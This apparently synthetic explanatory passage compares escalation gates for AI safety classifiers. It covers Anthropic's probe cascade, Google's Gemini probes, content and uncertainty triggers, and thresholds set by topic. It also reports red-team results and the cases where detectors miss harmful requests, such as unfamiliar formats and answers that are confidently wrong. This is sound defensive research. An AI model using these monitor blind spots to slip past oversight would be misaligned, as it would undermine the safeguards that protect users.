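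The reduction in computation comes mainly from the first stage. In an earlier version, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much computation as the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic takes one unit of computation, that version takes 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43 units. The probe that replaced it adds almost no computation and escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the new version takes about 0.055 units, an eightfold reduction that matches the published figure. Compared with an older system in which one classifier processed all traffic, computation fell by a factor of about 40, partly because the new classifier is more efficient.

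Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment, a trial on real traffic alongside the live service, for a month from 1 December 2025. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, a figure that includes correct refusals, so it wrongly flagged at most one query in 2,000. Only about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without blocking users.

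Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's 0.05% with 0.38% for the first published version. Two of their intermediate systems had slightly lower rates on the same measure, 0.036% and 0.038%, but the new system uses less computation than those two and resists misuse better. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat it and found one serious vulnerability.

### Google's probe escalates when it is unsure

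Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They also paired a probe with a language model, but used two thresholds. They relied on the probe alone when its score was very low or very high, and ran the language model only when the score fell in between.

With invented thresholds of 0.30 for Anthropic's design and 0.30 and 0.90 for Google's, the two rules treat the same scores as follows.

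| Probe's estimate that the request is harmful | Anthropic's rule | Google's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | let it through | let it through |
| 0.55 | escalate | escalate |
| 0.98 | escalate | flag without escalating |

Google's rule therefore depends on a content detector's uncertainty about whether the request belongs to a forbidden category, not on uncertainty about what the chat model should answer.

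Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the inference cost of running Flash on everything. Beyond the best point, sending more inputs to Flash increased the error. The ranking is uncertain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. It also depends on Kramár and colleagues' value judgment that false alarms on ordinary traffic should count ten times as much as missed attacks.

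Tests show that a content trigger can fail even on a topic it was built to recognize. One probe missed about 10% of harmful requests in a format like its training data and 88% in an unfamiliar format. A redesigned probe trained on the same kind of data missed 9% in the familiar format and 3% in the unfamiliar one. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini products.

### Which errors each trigger can catch

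Whether a gate catches a wrong fast answer depends on the model's confidence and on whether the content detector recognizes the case.

| Wrong fast answer | Detector recognizes the case | Detector doesn't recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Model is unsure | either trigger | uncertainty trigger only |
| Model is confident | content trigger only | neither |

The main advantage of a content trigger is that it can escalate messages that a fast model would answer badly but confidently. For example, a mention of suicide alone can trigger escalation, even if repeated samples from the model would all agree on a bad reply.

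An uncertainty trigger has an advantage when a moral problem turns up in a request that doesn't look moral. Suppose a man asks for a warm letter persuading his elderly aunt to sign over her house before her children visit. A detector for distress or weapons wouldn't flag this request. But if the fast model's answers vary between writing the letter and asking whether the aunt has had independent advice, an uncertainty gate can escalate the request even if nobody has listed "pressure on elderly relatives" as a category.

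If the model treats the request as an ordinary writing task, it may write the letter with full confidence, and neither trigger will work. In August 2025, OpenAI gave a similar example, in which a user who hasn't slept for two nights cheerfully says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI said ChatGPT might not recognize the danger, or might take the message as play. A distress detector could also miss him because he sounds happy. A developer can train the detector on this case, but only after someone has thought of it.

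### Using both triggers

The simplest way to combine a content trigger with an uncertainty trigger is to escalate a case when either one responds. How much this helps depends on how many of the same errors they catch. If the content trigger catches 40 of 100 wrong fast answers and the uncertainty trigger catches 60, together they catch between 60 and 100.

| Overlap between the triggers | Errors caught by at least one |
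|---|---|
| The uncertainty trigger catches all 40 as well | 60 |
| The triggers are independent | 76 |
| No error triggers both | 100 |

In the middle row, the content trigger misses 60% of the errors and the uncertainty trigger misses 40%, so both miss 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. The combination also escalates more cases than either trigger alone. A fair comparison would give the uncertainty trigger the same total number of escalations, since it would also catch more errors if it escalated at a lower level of uncertainty.

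Anthropic provides the closest evidence on independence. On exchanges from attempts to misuse the system, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also blocked more harmful exchanges than combining the two classifiers. This supports pairing detectors that work in different ways. But the probe and the classifiers were all content detectors trained to recognize the same kind of harm, so the result doesn't show whether a content trigger and an uncertainty trigger miss different errors.

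Either result is plausible. A content detector that reads a model's internal activity may pick up information that the model's final confidence lacks, as SafeRoute's router may have done. But a request in an unfamiliar style might mislead both the model and the detector.

A gate could also set its confidence threshold by topic. The rule for when to deliberate gives a higher threshold where errors are worse. Suppose deliberation is right 95% of the time on both self-harm and wedding etiquette. If an error about self-harm is 100 times as bad as having to deliberate, the threshold is 94%. If an error about wedding etiquette is four times as bad, the threshold is 70%. A fast answer with 80% confidence would then stand for wedding etiquette but trigger deliberation for self-harm.

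A wrong answer given with 97% confidence would still pass both thresholds. For the few topics where such errors would do the most harm, a developer could escalate every case regardless of confidence, if the second step gives better answers on those topics. An experiment on moral verdicts could test this by running both triggers on the same cases, deliberating on all of them, and counting how many of the errors corrected by deliberation each trigger would have caught alone.
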